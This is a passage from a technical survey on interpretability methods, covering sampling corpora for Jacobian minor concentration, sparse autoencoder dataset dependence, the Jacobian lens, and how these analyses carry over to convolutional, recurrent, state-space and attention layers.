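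Tests of Freedman's conjecture that concentrated minors mark concepts could produce the same illusion. The obvious test is to collect the inputs at which a group of neurons has its largest minors and look for a common theme. If those inputs also lie close together, researchers would often find a theme whether or not the group represents anything. They would need to repeat the test with random groups of neurons and with a second corpus.

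### What the strongest examples leave out

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead even when the corpus is good. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature in an image model whose strongest examples all contain a tennis ball. At lower activations, the images mostly show green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a clear ball. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would conclude that the feature detects balls.

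*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares explanations based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly with explanations based on examples from the whole range of activation. The explanations from top examples were more specific, but they missed more of the inputs that activate the feature, especially those that activate it only weakly. An evaluation that also uses only top examples does not detect this flaw. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) includes a demonstration in which a model's known bias was visible in examples from the middle of the range but not in the top examples.

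The remedy is to sample the same number of examples from each tenth of the range. For minors, this means examining inputs with low and medium concentration as well as those with the highest.

Random sampling can also change which results stand out. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models, using four automatic measures of how well an explanation fits a feature. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the average scores barely changed, but the features ranked differently. On three of the four measures, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. On one measure, rankings agreed similarly poorly between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general web text, so specialized subject matter is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

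Some of this noise comes from the language models that write and score the explanations. The participation ratio at a given input doesn't depend on these explanations, so it should be more stable. To check this, researchers could rank layer pairs by concentration on two separate draws of inputs and compare the rankings before investigating the top pair.

### Features that depend on the corpus

Sparse autoencoders are more sensitive to the choice of corpus because they learn their features from it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, and the other on 400 million tokens from conversations with chatbots.

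Kissane and colleagues compared how well two autoencoders, one trained on chat data and one on web text, represented the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single feature from the chat-trained autoencoder approximated this direction better than 32 features from the web-trained one. The difference was only modest on a standard quality measure. On chat data, the chat-trained autoencoder explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-trained one 75%. They suggest that harmful instructions are so rare on the web that an autoencoder with limited capacity doesn't learn a feature for them.

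The choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model (the version before chat training) with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder per corpus and model, so they couldn't compare the effect of the corpus with the effect of the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, but different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. A difference between autoencoders trained on different corpora is therefore informative only if it exceeds the difference between seeds.

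The corpus can also affect how much the seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the share of features that two seeds had in common. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the share was 29% with text the model generated and 13% with FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. In five other models, the share with web text was about the same as with self-generated text or slightly higher, although they had expected it to be lower.

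How much data is enough depends on the question. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one configuration on Gemma 2, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, the share was still only 29%. Likewise, a sample that gives a stable average concentration for a layer may be far too small to identify which groups of neurons are responsible.

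### How much a sample can miss

Researchers can't observe how a network responds to inputs missing from their sample. *FADE* (2025) reports that several features of a sparse autoencoder had no activating examples because the dataset used to describe them left out the relevant concepts, such as line breaks. A researcher might have mistaken these features for dead ones.

When an event doesn't occur in a sample, we can still calculate how common it might be. If it occurs on a share p of inputs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

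(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n sampled inputs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 inputs without the event, its rate could still be 0.3%, so a model that answers a billion requests could produce it three million times. A million inputs without the event lower the limit to 3,000 occurrences per billion requests. To be 95% confident that the event happens less than once per billion requests on average, we would need about three billion inputs without it.

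The same limit applies to the xor networks but is much less worrying there. If 1,000 random points have a 5% chance of all missing a region, that region takes up 0.3% of the cube, the size of a box about 0.29 wide. Nearby points surround it, and a network with 32 smooth neurons has limited capacity to behave differently inside it. Testing a million more points to check this takes little time. For a language model, 0.3% of requests could be all those written in one language, and the model's behavior on other requests may be a poor guide to how it handles them.

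The rule assumes independent draws from the population of interest. If a sample contains only web text, the limit applies only to web text, however large the sample is. Tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. A thousand prompts of 128 tokens contain 128,000 positions, but if the scores at any two positions in the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the average score is only as precise as an average over about 9,300 independent positions. For a property of whole prompts, such as their language, n is 1,000.

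An overall limit can also be weak for a particular kind of input. If 1% of requests involve computer code, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. An event that doesn't occur in those ten could still occur in up to 26% of all code requests. If it also didn't occur in a separate sample of 300 code requests, this limit would fall to about 1%.

Separate sampling also makes rare events easier to measure if researchers know roughly where they occur. Suppose one request in a million triggers some behavior, and all the triggers belong to a category that makes up one request in 10,000. The rate within the category is then one in 100, so 10,000 requests from it would produce about 100 events. An ordinary sample would need 100 million requests to produce as many. If some triggers fall outside the category, this estimate misses them, and the 3/n limit still applies to those.

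For a continuous quantity such as a concentration score, researchers can also fit a curve to the highest values in the sample and extend it to rarer values. This works if the rare inputs are more extreme versions of common ones, but a new kind of input may not follow the curve.

### The Jacobian lens

Averaging over inputs causes a different difficulty, which the Jacobian lens illustrates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method for estimating which words a language model's internal state makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

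A transformer turns the final vector in its residual stream into a score for each token by multiplying it by an unembedding matrix W_U. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which works only if those layers use similar coordinates. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier vector into the coordinates of the final layer with an average Jacobian:

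J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ at token position t, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The average runs over prompts, positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's original training data.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

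In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the activations' component along the lens's direction for "Soccer" with an equal component along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test with 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

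Other tests used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out that a description refers to Mars before giving the planet's color. On all six types of prompt, the Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate concept more reliably than the logit lens, although the margin was modest for two types. It also did better than the tuned lens, which fits a linear map to predict the model's final output.

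The lens outperformed both of the other lenses even when averaged over only ten prompts, and more prompts improved it modestly. The individual Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the method of averaging to matter, but using the median instead of the mean made little difference to the test results. Ten prompts are therefore enough to estimate a useful average, but they provide little information about how much Jacobians vary from one prompt to another.

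The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". Its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

### How the average differs from its members

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual Jacobians behind such an average in four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers took six prompts from each of 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, code, poems, contracts and recipes. They computed the Jacobian at eight positions per prompt, which gave 768 Jacobians per model, each from the middle block to the last block and one token ahead.

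They then plotted the 100 largest singular values of every Jacobian and of the mean Jacobian in two dimensions, and compared the singular vectors in separate plots. The mean's singular values had a different profile from those of the individual Jacobians. Averaging can change the profile. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) each stretch one direction ten times as much as the other, but their mean, with entries (0.55, 0.55), stretches both equally.

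The plots alone don't show that the mean is a poor summary. If many matrices share a common core and differ by random noise, their mean will also look unlike any of them, because the noise cancels. To judge the mean as a summary, we need to know what averaging preserves.

Ostrow and colleagues answer this with an exact formula. If v is a direction in the residual stream with length 1, and J is the average Jacobian, then

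‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The other two lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the response points the same way at different later tokens, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high if it points the same way in different contexts. If a change along v has a large effect in every context but the effect reverses direction in half of them, ρ_c can be zero, in which case v disappears from the average. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large and point the same way across tokens and contexts.

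To check this in the four open models, they computed the average Jacobian from Wikipedia articles and measured its leading directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. These directions had larger and more coherent effects than random ones, and all three factors declined from the first direction to the fiftieth. They also trained small transformers to track several hidden variables and varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated, and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens generally ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted.

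The theory explains some of Gurnee and colleagues' results. When they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens partway through. A concept that stays relevant throughout a passage has a persistent effect that survives averaging. The theory also explains why the lens's directions can matter even though they account for little of the variance in activations, since none of the three factors depends on that variance.

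The lens still serves its intended purpose. Swaps in individual prompts changed the answers, so the average directions do matter in particular cases. But the model may still use a concept that is missing from the lens, in a way that depends on the context. Ostrow and colleagues suggest variants of the lens that emphasize rapidly changing information. For the open models, they fitted the lens to only one dataset, layer and range of later tokens, so the effect of the choice of corpus remains unclear.

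### Why averaging would erase KA geometry

The small-scale studies of minor concentration compute the participation ratio at each input and then average the ratios. This order matters because averaging the Jacobians first and computing one ratio from the result would remove much of the pattern under study.

With one hidden layer, averaging the Jacobians D(x)A over the data replaces each neuron's slope with its average. A neuron that is flat on half of the inputs and has a slope of 1 on the rest gets an average slope of 0.5, so its row in the averaged Jacobian is no longer near zero. In the ideal Kolmogorov-Arnold map with two inputs and five neurons, the Jacobian at any single point has at most one nonzero minor of size 2. The active rows change from point to point, so the average can have five nonzero rows and ten nonzero minors of that size.

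The effect on the participation ratio can be large. Suppose 16 of 32 neurons are active at every input, all neurons are active equally often, and the minors of the weight matrix are about equal in size. With three inputs, each Jacobian has 560 nonzero minors of size 3 and a ratio of about 24. The average Jacobian has 4,960 roughly equal minors and a ratio of about 70, which is the maximum.

Near-dead neurons, by contrast, have rows that are close to zero at every input, so those rows stay close to zero in the average Jacobian. The effect of unequal weights also remains after averaging. Comparing the concentration of the average Jacobian with the typical concentration of the individual Jacobians could therefore help separate a fixed pattern from one that depends on the input. In deep networks, entries can also change sign between inputs and cancel in the average, so a difference between the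 two values would not always come from flat neurons.

Even an average of ratios can hide important differences between inputs. An average of 5 could mean that every input has a ratio near 5, or that 90% of inputs have a ratio of 1 and the rest have a ratio of 41.

### What a sampling report should contain

Researchers studying minors in a large model should first state which population of inputs their claims cover, such as a month of requests to a chatbot or the text the model was trained on. Different populations can give different results, and "natural text" is too vague a description for others to draw a comparable sample.

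It should then list the strata, the categories it sampled separately, and give the number of inputs from each and its share of the population. Equal numbers are useful for comparing categories, but an overall average has to weight each category by its share. The 16 datasets in Ostrow and colleagues' comparison cover a wide range of text, but they don't reflect how often people use a model for recipes or contracts.

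The sample size should be reported as the number of independent units as well as the number of measurements. The 768 Jacobians per model come from only 96 prompts. If a property of whole prompts never appeared, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its frequency, compared with 0.4% if all 768 Jacobians were independent. Within one dataset of six prompts, the limit is 39%. Sample size also limits the values some statistics can take. For example, dimensionality measured with the formula from Chun and colleagues can't exceed the number of inputs.

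The study should report the spread of the concentration scores across inputs as well as the average, for example by giving the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in each stratum. It should also say how the researchers chose any individual examples they discuss.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the analysis on a second corpus with the same layer pair, minor size and measure. To interpret the result, they can split the first corpus randomly in half and compare the results from the two halves. If the results differ no more between the corpora than between the halves, the researchers have found no sign that the result depends on the corpus. If they differ much more, the researchers should limit the claim to the kind of text in which it holds.

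## Convolutional and recurrent networks

Repeating an analysis on a second corpus tests whether a finding depends on the data, but not whether it depends on the kind of network. Freedman and Mulligan named the variety of architectures as the last of their three obstacles. Freedman's thought experiment about a face involves a convolutional network, but there appears to be no published study of minor concentration in a real convolutional or recurrent network. Even so, the architectures alone determine much of what such a study would find.

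### Local filters and structural zeros

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small window of the input, and all the neurons apply the same few weights, known as a filter, to their own windows. With six inputs in a row and a filter (w₁, w₂, w₃), the window fits in four positions, so the layer has four neurons and this weight matrix:

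```
w₁  w₂  w₃  0   0   0
0   w₁  w₂  w₃  0   0
0   0   w₁  w₂  w₃  0
0   0   0   w₁  w₂  w₃
```

The Jacobian is this matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of its neuron's activation function. Twelve of its 24 entries are structural zeros, meaning they are zero for any weights.

A minor of size 2 can be nonzero only if we can pair its two neurons with its two inputs so that each neuron's window contains its paired input. Neurons 1 and 4 have separate windows, so one input must come from each window, which allows 3 · 3 = 9 of the 15 pairs of inputs. The two pairs of neurons two positions apart allow 8 pairs of inputs each, and the three pairs of neighbors allow 6 each. So 9 + 2 · 8 + 3 · 6 = 43 of the 90 minors can be nonzero, and the other 47 are structural zeros. The same method works for larger minors.

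| Minor size | Minors | Structural zeros | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 47 | 52% |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 38% |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

An untrained convolutional layer therefore looks more concentrated than the dense Gaussian matrices that Freedman proposed as a baseline. For size 1, a dense 4-by-6 Gaussian matrix has an average participation ratio of 3.95, while our layer, with three random Gaussian weights and equal slopes, averages 3.0. The layer's ratio is thus 24% lower before any training. By comparison, training on xor lowered the size-1 ratio by only 3% in Freedman and Mulligan's widest networks.

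The difference is much larger for images. A 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image gives 26 · 26 = 676 neurons, and each row of the Jacobian has at most 9 nonzero entries out of 784. Even if all those entries were equal, the participation ratio would be 78, compared with a maximum of 728 for a dense matrix of the same shape. The order-2 Rényi score would be 0.34, close to the 0.38 that the 32-neuron xor networks reached after training in the repetition by Fernández and colleagues.

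Most of the minors that can be nonzero also give little information about joint behavior. A size-2 minor is a difference of two products, and in our example both products can be nonzero only when two neighboring neurons share both inputs, which happens in 3 of the 43 minors. Each of the other 40 is a single product of two entries, so it adds no information beyond the entries themselves. In particular, we can't use it to detect nearly proportional rows, which was the main reason for measuring minors instead of counting flat neurons.

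### What weight sharing changes

The 676 neurons of the image layer share nine weights and one bias, while a fully connected layer of the same size would have 529,984 weights. Changing one shared weight affects every row of the Jacobian. If the middle weight of our three-weight filter shrinks to zero, four entries become zero. The filter (−1, 0, 1), a simple edge detector, leaves only 22 of the 43 possible nonzero minors of size 2. This concentration is the same at every input, so it isn't the input-dependent pattern of KA geometry.

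Weight sharing also makes neurons go flat together. Most of a handwritten digit's image is blank, and every neuron with a blank window receives the same total. Whether hundreds of neurons are flat can therefore depend on a single filter and its bias, and counting them as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. Weight sharing also makes the baseline noisy. The untrained layer in our example can have a size-1 participation ratio anywhere from 2 to 3.46, depending on its three weights, so researchers would need many filters or random seeds to estimate the average well.

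### Baselines matched to the architecture

Structural zeros don't change the participation ratio, because they add nothing to either of its sums. They become a problem when we compare the ratio with its maximum, or with the value for a dense random matrix or a fully connected network. There are two obvious remedies, which correct different errors.

One option is to compare the trained network with an untrained network of the same architecture, as the studies of fully connected networks already do. Both networks have the same structural zeros and pattern of weight sharing, so the ratio of their participation ratios reflects only what changed in training. But this ratio doesn't show how close either network is to the least or greatest possible concentration.

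The other remedy is to count only the minors that can be nonzero. In the Rényi-based score, this means replacing N = 90 with N = 43. The edge detector, with 22 equal minors, then scores 0.18 instead of 0.31. A score of 1 still means that only one minor is nonzero, and a score near 0 now means that the 43 minors are about equal. With shared weights the score can't be exactly 0, because no three weights make all 43 minors equal, so a study should use the untrained baseline as well.

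Sampling also requires restricting the count to minors that can be nonzero. For any three neurons in our image layer, there are about 80 million groups of three pixels, at most 729 of which can give a nonzero minor. A grid of 100 million random minors, like the one Vanherreweghe and colleagues drew, would contain only about 900 that could be nonzero. Histograms of all the minors would also hardly change during training. At size 2, at least 99.97% of the minors are zero both before and after training, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the histograms is less than 0.03% of its value for the minors that can be nonzero.

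Rotating the neurons of a convolutional layer doesn't give a matched baseline, because the rotation fills in entries that the architecture fixes at zero. With the filter (1, 1, 1) and equal slopes, a random rotation raises the sum of the entries' absolute values by about 17% on average. In a fully connected layer, we might interpret a difference of that size as learned alignment with the neuron axes.

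### Channels, strides, pooling and depth

Real convolutional layers apply many filters to each window, and each filter's output is a channel. The neurons at one position then share all their inputs, which creates more minors with two products. Adding a second filter to our example raises the number of such minors from 3 of 43 possible minors to 24 of 184.

Channels also offer a way to avoid structural zeros altogether. With 32 filters, the neurons at one position have a dense 32-by-9 Jacobian with respect to their own window, so the layer works like a small fully connected layer with nine inputs, applied to 676 windows. Each window's Jacobian has 416,640 minors of size 3, few enough for a computer to calculate them all. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem requires at least 19 hidden neurons for nine inputs. This layer meets the theorem's width requirement, unlike the digit classifiers. Measuring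 each window separately would probably be the best first experiment on a convolutional network. It suits the first layer best, because a second layer of the same kind would receive 9 · 32 = 288 inputs per window.

A stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. Larger strides reduce the overlap between windows. With a stride of three, our example has two neurons whose windows do not overlap, and none of their minors has two nonzero products.

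Pooling combines neighboring outputs, and max pooling keeps only the largest of them. Small changes to the other outputs then have no effect on the result, so the derivatives with respect to them are zero. Which derivatives are zero depends on the input, as in KA geometry, but this also happens with random weights. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one that has the same pooling corrects for this. Counting possible minors doesn't, because a minor that is zero for one input could be nonzero for another.

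Depth gradually removes the structural zeros. With 3-by-3 filters and no pooling or strides, the window of pixels that can influence a neuron grows from 3 by 3 in the first layer to 5 by 5 in the second and 21 by 21 in the tenth, or from 1.1% to 56% of the image. An untrained network would therefore seem less concentrated in its later layers when measured from the input. The digit classifiers also had a weaker signal in their second layer than in their first. In a convolutional network, raw scores could show the same trend before any learning, so each layer needs its own baseline.

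### Jacobians through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory, the hidden state. A simple version updates the state h at time t from the previous state and the new input x:

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

The weights W and U and the bias b are the same at every step. If D_t is the diagonal matrix of slopes at time t, the Jacobian of the state at time t with respect to the state at an earlier time s is

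J = D_t W · D_{t−1} W · … · D_{s+1} W

In a recurrent network, the pairs of layers become pairs of time steps. A sequence of 128 items has 129 states, including the initial one, which gives 8,256 pairs. These pairs are far from independent because every step uses the same weights W.

Repeatedly multiplying by W stretches some directions more than others, and the difference compounds. Suppose every activation slope is 1 and W has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The singular values of W are 1 and 0.5, so after t steps the singular values of the product Wᵗ are 1 and 0.5ᵗ.

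| Steps | First row of the Jacobian | Size-2 minor | Minor ÷ largest entry squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.00098 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 0.5000, 0.5000 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000038 |

The entries settle near 0.5 while the minor keeps halving, so the two rows become almost proportional. With a fixed cutoff, this pair would eventually count as a dependent zero even if the network had learned nothing. Long products of matrices generally behave this way. The main exception is a W that only rotates, with equal slopes throughout, because it stretches every direction equally.

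The participation ratio doesn't change if all the minors shrink by the same factor, but it does change when one direction dominates the Jacobian. Each entry is then approximately the product of one number for its row and one for its column. In a wide network with random weights, this lowers the participation ratio of the size-1 minors, which are the individual entries, from about 80% of its maximum to about 64%. An untrained network therefore becomes more concentrated as the time gap grows.

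A fair comparison uses an untrained network and the same time gap, but even that can exaggerate a small change. In a case like the one above, suppose training lowers the ratio of the second singular value to the first from 0.9 to 0.8. After 20 steps, the relative size of the size-2 minors falls from 12% to about 1%. Measuring single steps avoids this exaggeration. The one-step Jacobian D_t W has the same form as in a network with one hidden layer, so researchers can compute the minors of W once and reuse them at every step. The theorem's proof still doesn't apply to this map, because it requires more than twice as many outputs as inputs and this map has equal numbers of each. The map from the new input to the state could meet that condition.

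### The memory of state-space models

Recent recurrent language models such as Mamba are state-space models, whose memory follows a simpler rule. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) give the update for its successor, Mamba-2, in *The Key Handoff*:

m_t = a_t m_{t−1} + B_t x_tᵀ

Here the memory m_t is a matrix, a_t is a decay factor, and the last term writes the value x_t under the key B_t. For a fixed prompt, the decay factors and the new terms don't depend on the layer's own earlier memory. The Jacobian between two times is therefore the identity matrix multiplied by the decay factors in between.

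Minor concentration can't be used to study learning in this Jacobian, because training doesn't change it. A size-k minor is nonzero only if its rows and columns have the same indices, and all the nonzero minors are equal. If M minors are nonzero, there are M² minors in total, and the Rényi-based score is 1 − log M / log M² = 0.5. The score is the same for any weights, trained or not, and for any prompt, time gap or minor size below the maximum.

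*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives equations for the original Mamba in which each memory value has its own decay factor. The Jacobian is still diagonal, but its entries become more unequal over successive tokens. After 100 tokens, a constant decay factor of 0.99 leaves 37% of a value, while a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.003%. A search for KA geometry in these models should therefore start elsewhere, for example with the maps between blocks at a single token.

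### Methods that carried over from transformers

Most interpretability research is on transformers. Even among these, most of the evidence on sparse autoencoder variants comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma, according to Barez and colleagues, who say it is unclear whether the findings hold in others.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made an early test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They applied three methods to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model:

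- **Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream to make some behavior more or less likely. It worked on the recurrent models, though often more weakly than on transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behavior was 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size.
- **The tuned lens**, which reads a model's developing prediction from its intermediate layers, worked as it does in transformers, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.
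- **Probes** recovered correct answers from models fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. With most types of probe, the results were slightly better for Mamba than for the transformer.

Paulo and colleagues had expected the recurrent models' compressed memory to make them easier to steer. They adapted the steering method to change this memory directly. This also worked, but combining the two kinds of steering added only a little to the effect.

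All three standard methods use the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers, so they don't require individual neurons to correspond. Minors do depend on neurons, and *Towards Universality* found almost no correspondence between the neurons of Mamba and those of a Pythia transformer of about the same size, trained on the same data. Features from sparse autoencoders matched much better. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its closest match was 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in a second Pythia model trained from another seed. Because the second Pythia model matched only slightly better than Mamba, the difference in architecture accounts for little of the mismatch.

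Minor concentration doesn't require matching neurons, so it could still appear in both transformers and Mamba. But Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons, so researchers would have to decide which of its activations to use as the rows of the Jacobian.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison without a baseline in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. They score a pair of features by dividing the number of tokens that activate both by the number that activate at least one. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and anything above 0.35 counted as aligned, a threshold chosen from the observed scores. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance and so count as aligned. They acknowledge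 that they had no baseline distribution and suggest using random pairs to get one.

### What researchers had to adapt

Circuit methods were harder to transfer to other architectures. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models with seven architectures to recall which value followed a given key earlier in a sequence. They corrupted the key, then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see which restorations recovered the answer. Transformers stored the key's information at the value token, as induction heads do. When the researchers restored the inputs to whole blocks, Mamba seemed instead to retrieve the answer in a single step.

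Restoring activations inside the block changed that conclusion. It showed that Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, linked keys to values. The same intervention at a coarser level had missed this. *Towards Universality* also traced induction in a pretrained Mamba model to this convolution, which writes the information into memory one token later than a researcher familiar with transformers would expect. Here, too, the choice of where a layer begins and ends could determine whether a pattern is visible.

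Sometimes the unit of analysis in one architecture has no clear equivalent in another. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vector heads, the heads that encode a prompt's task, in models of about a billion parameters. They treated the heads of state-space layers like attention heads. Mamba has only one such head per layer, too few for the top 2% to include any. Steering with function vector heads improved performance on factual tasks in transformers and Mamba, but barely did so in Mamba-2. Disabling these heads in Mamba-2 still reduced performance about as much as in other models. They may serve another purpose, or each may be too small to encode a task by itself.

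Some attribution methods fail on Mamba unless they are modified. These methods divide a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), the shares don't add up on Mamba because its updates depend on the input. One workaround is to rewrite a Mamba layer as an implicit form of attention.

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Kale and colleagues tested twelve models, both hybrids and ordinary transformers, on questions that need two facts, such as who owns a ball and where that person is. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another that placed the same person elsewhere. If the model then answered with the person's location in the second prompt, the copied vector carried the person's identity rather than a finished answer. The procedure worked unchanged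 in all twelve models.

Measuring the residual stream couldn't show what the recurrent layers had stored, because their memory is separate from it. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested whether retrieval in hybrid models, which combine attention and recurrent layers, depends only on attention. Disabling the attention heads removed retrieval. But when Kale and colleagues replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the answers of four of seven hybrids shifted toward the newly stored location, whose odds rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. One of the four was a smaller model made from a hybrid that showed no such effect, so a result from one model may not hold even for a closely related model with the same kind of memory.

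They also had the problem that structural zeros cause for minors. They calculated the effective number of attention layers that turn the person's identity into an answer, using an entropy much like the one in the Rényi-based scores. It was 1.7 to 2.0 in hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, and 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. This makes the hybrids look more concentrated, but they have few attention layers. Relative to an even spread over each model's own attention layers, the ordinary transformers are more concentrated.

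## Attention and residual connections

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent memory, so information can move from one token to another only through attention. This greatly increases the number of Jacobians to measure. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can make a Jacobian look concentrated before the network has learned anything.

### The Jacobian between two tokens

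Let x_j be the vector that enters an attention head at token j. The head's output at token t is a weighted average over that token and the ones before it:

y_t = Σⱼ a_tj V x_j, with j running from 1 to t

The value matrix V, which here includes the matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream, determines what the head copies. The head computes the attention weights a_tj by applying softmax to the scores x_tᵀ M x_j, where M is another learned matrix.

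A small change to an earlier token's vector x_s affects the output in two ways. It changes the vector that the head copies from s, which contributes a_ts V to the Jacobian. It also changes the score of s, at a rate given by the vector c = Mᵀx_t. If that score rises by a small amount ε, the weight on s rises by a_ts(1 − a_ts)ε, and every other weight a_tj falls by a_ts a_tj ε. Together these shifts move the output by a_ts(V x_s − y_t)ε. The full Jacobian is therefore

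∂y_t/∂x_s = a_ts [ V + (V x_s − y_t) cᵀ ]

The second term in the brackets has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of cᵀ. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) first derived the Jacobian of attention in closed form. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version that reduces to this formula when s comes before t.

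In a small example with two tokens, x_s = (2, 0) and x_t = (0, 2), V is the identity matrix, and c = (1, 1). Both scores are 2, so each weight is 1/2 and the output is (1, 1). Holding the weights fixed gives a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and a participation ratio of 1.41. Letting the weights vary changes the rows to (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0) and raises the ratio to 1.63 out of a possible 2.

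When s and t are the same token, changing its vector also changes all the other scores. This adds the term V C Mᵀ, where C is the attention-weighted covariance matrix of the token vectors. Kim and colleagues show that this term can grow without limit as the vectors spread apart, although the normalization before each attention layer prevents that in practice. *Echo* (2026) proves that the rank of this term is at most one less than the number of tokens. With a single token, this term is therefore zero. The rank-one term is also zero because V x_s equals y_t, so the head's Jacobian is V for any token.

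The changing attention weights also stop mattering when one token takes all the attention, and they matter little when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found in *Chaos in reason* that the entropy of the attention weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so neither case applies and the changing weights do contribute.

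### How attention weights affect the measures

For a single head and two different tokens, the weight a_ts multiplies every entry of the Jacobian, so it cancels in the participation ratio. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.001 while keeping the bracketed matrix fixed makes the size-3 minors a billion times smaller but leaves the ratio unchanged. An average of the ratio over all token pairs would therefore mostly describe pairs with little attention weight.

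Counting zero rows has the opposite problem. The cutoff for a zero row comes from the untrained network, where heads spread their attention fairly evenly. If a head learns during training to attend almost entirely to one token, the rows for all the other tokens fall below the cutoff, even if no neuron has gone flat.

Real layers have many heads, and their Jacobians add. The attention weights then no longer cancel, because a head that attends strongly to s contributes more than the others. Concentration can therefore vary between token pairs just because different heads are active. Grouping token pairs by attention weight before averaging would show this effect.

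The architecture also forces some of each head's minors to be zero. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, so each head passes information through 128 numbers. The rank-one term stays within the same 128 dimensions, so all of a single head's minors larger than 128 × 128 are zero.

### Half a million token pairs

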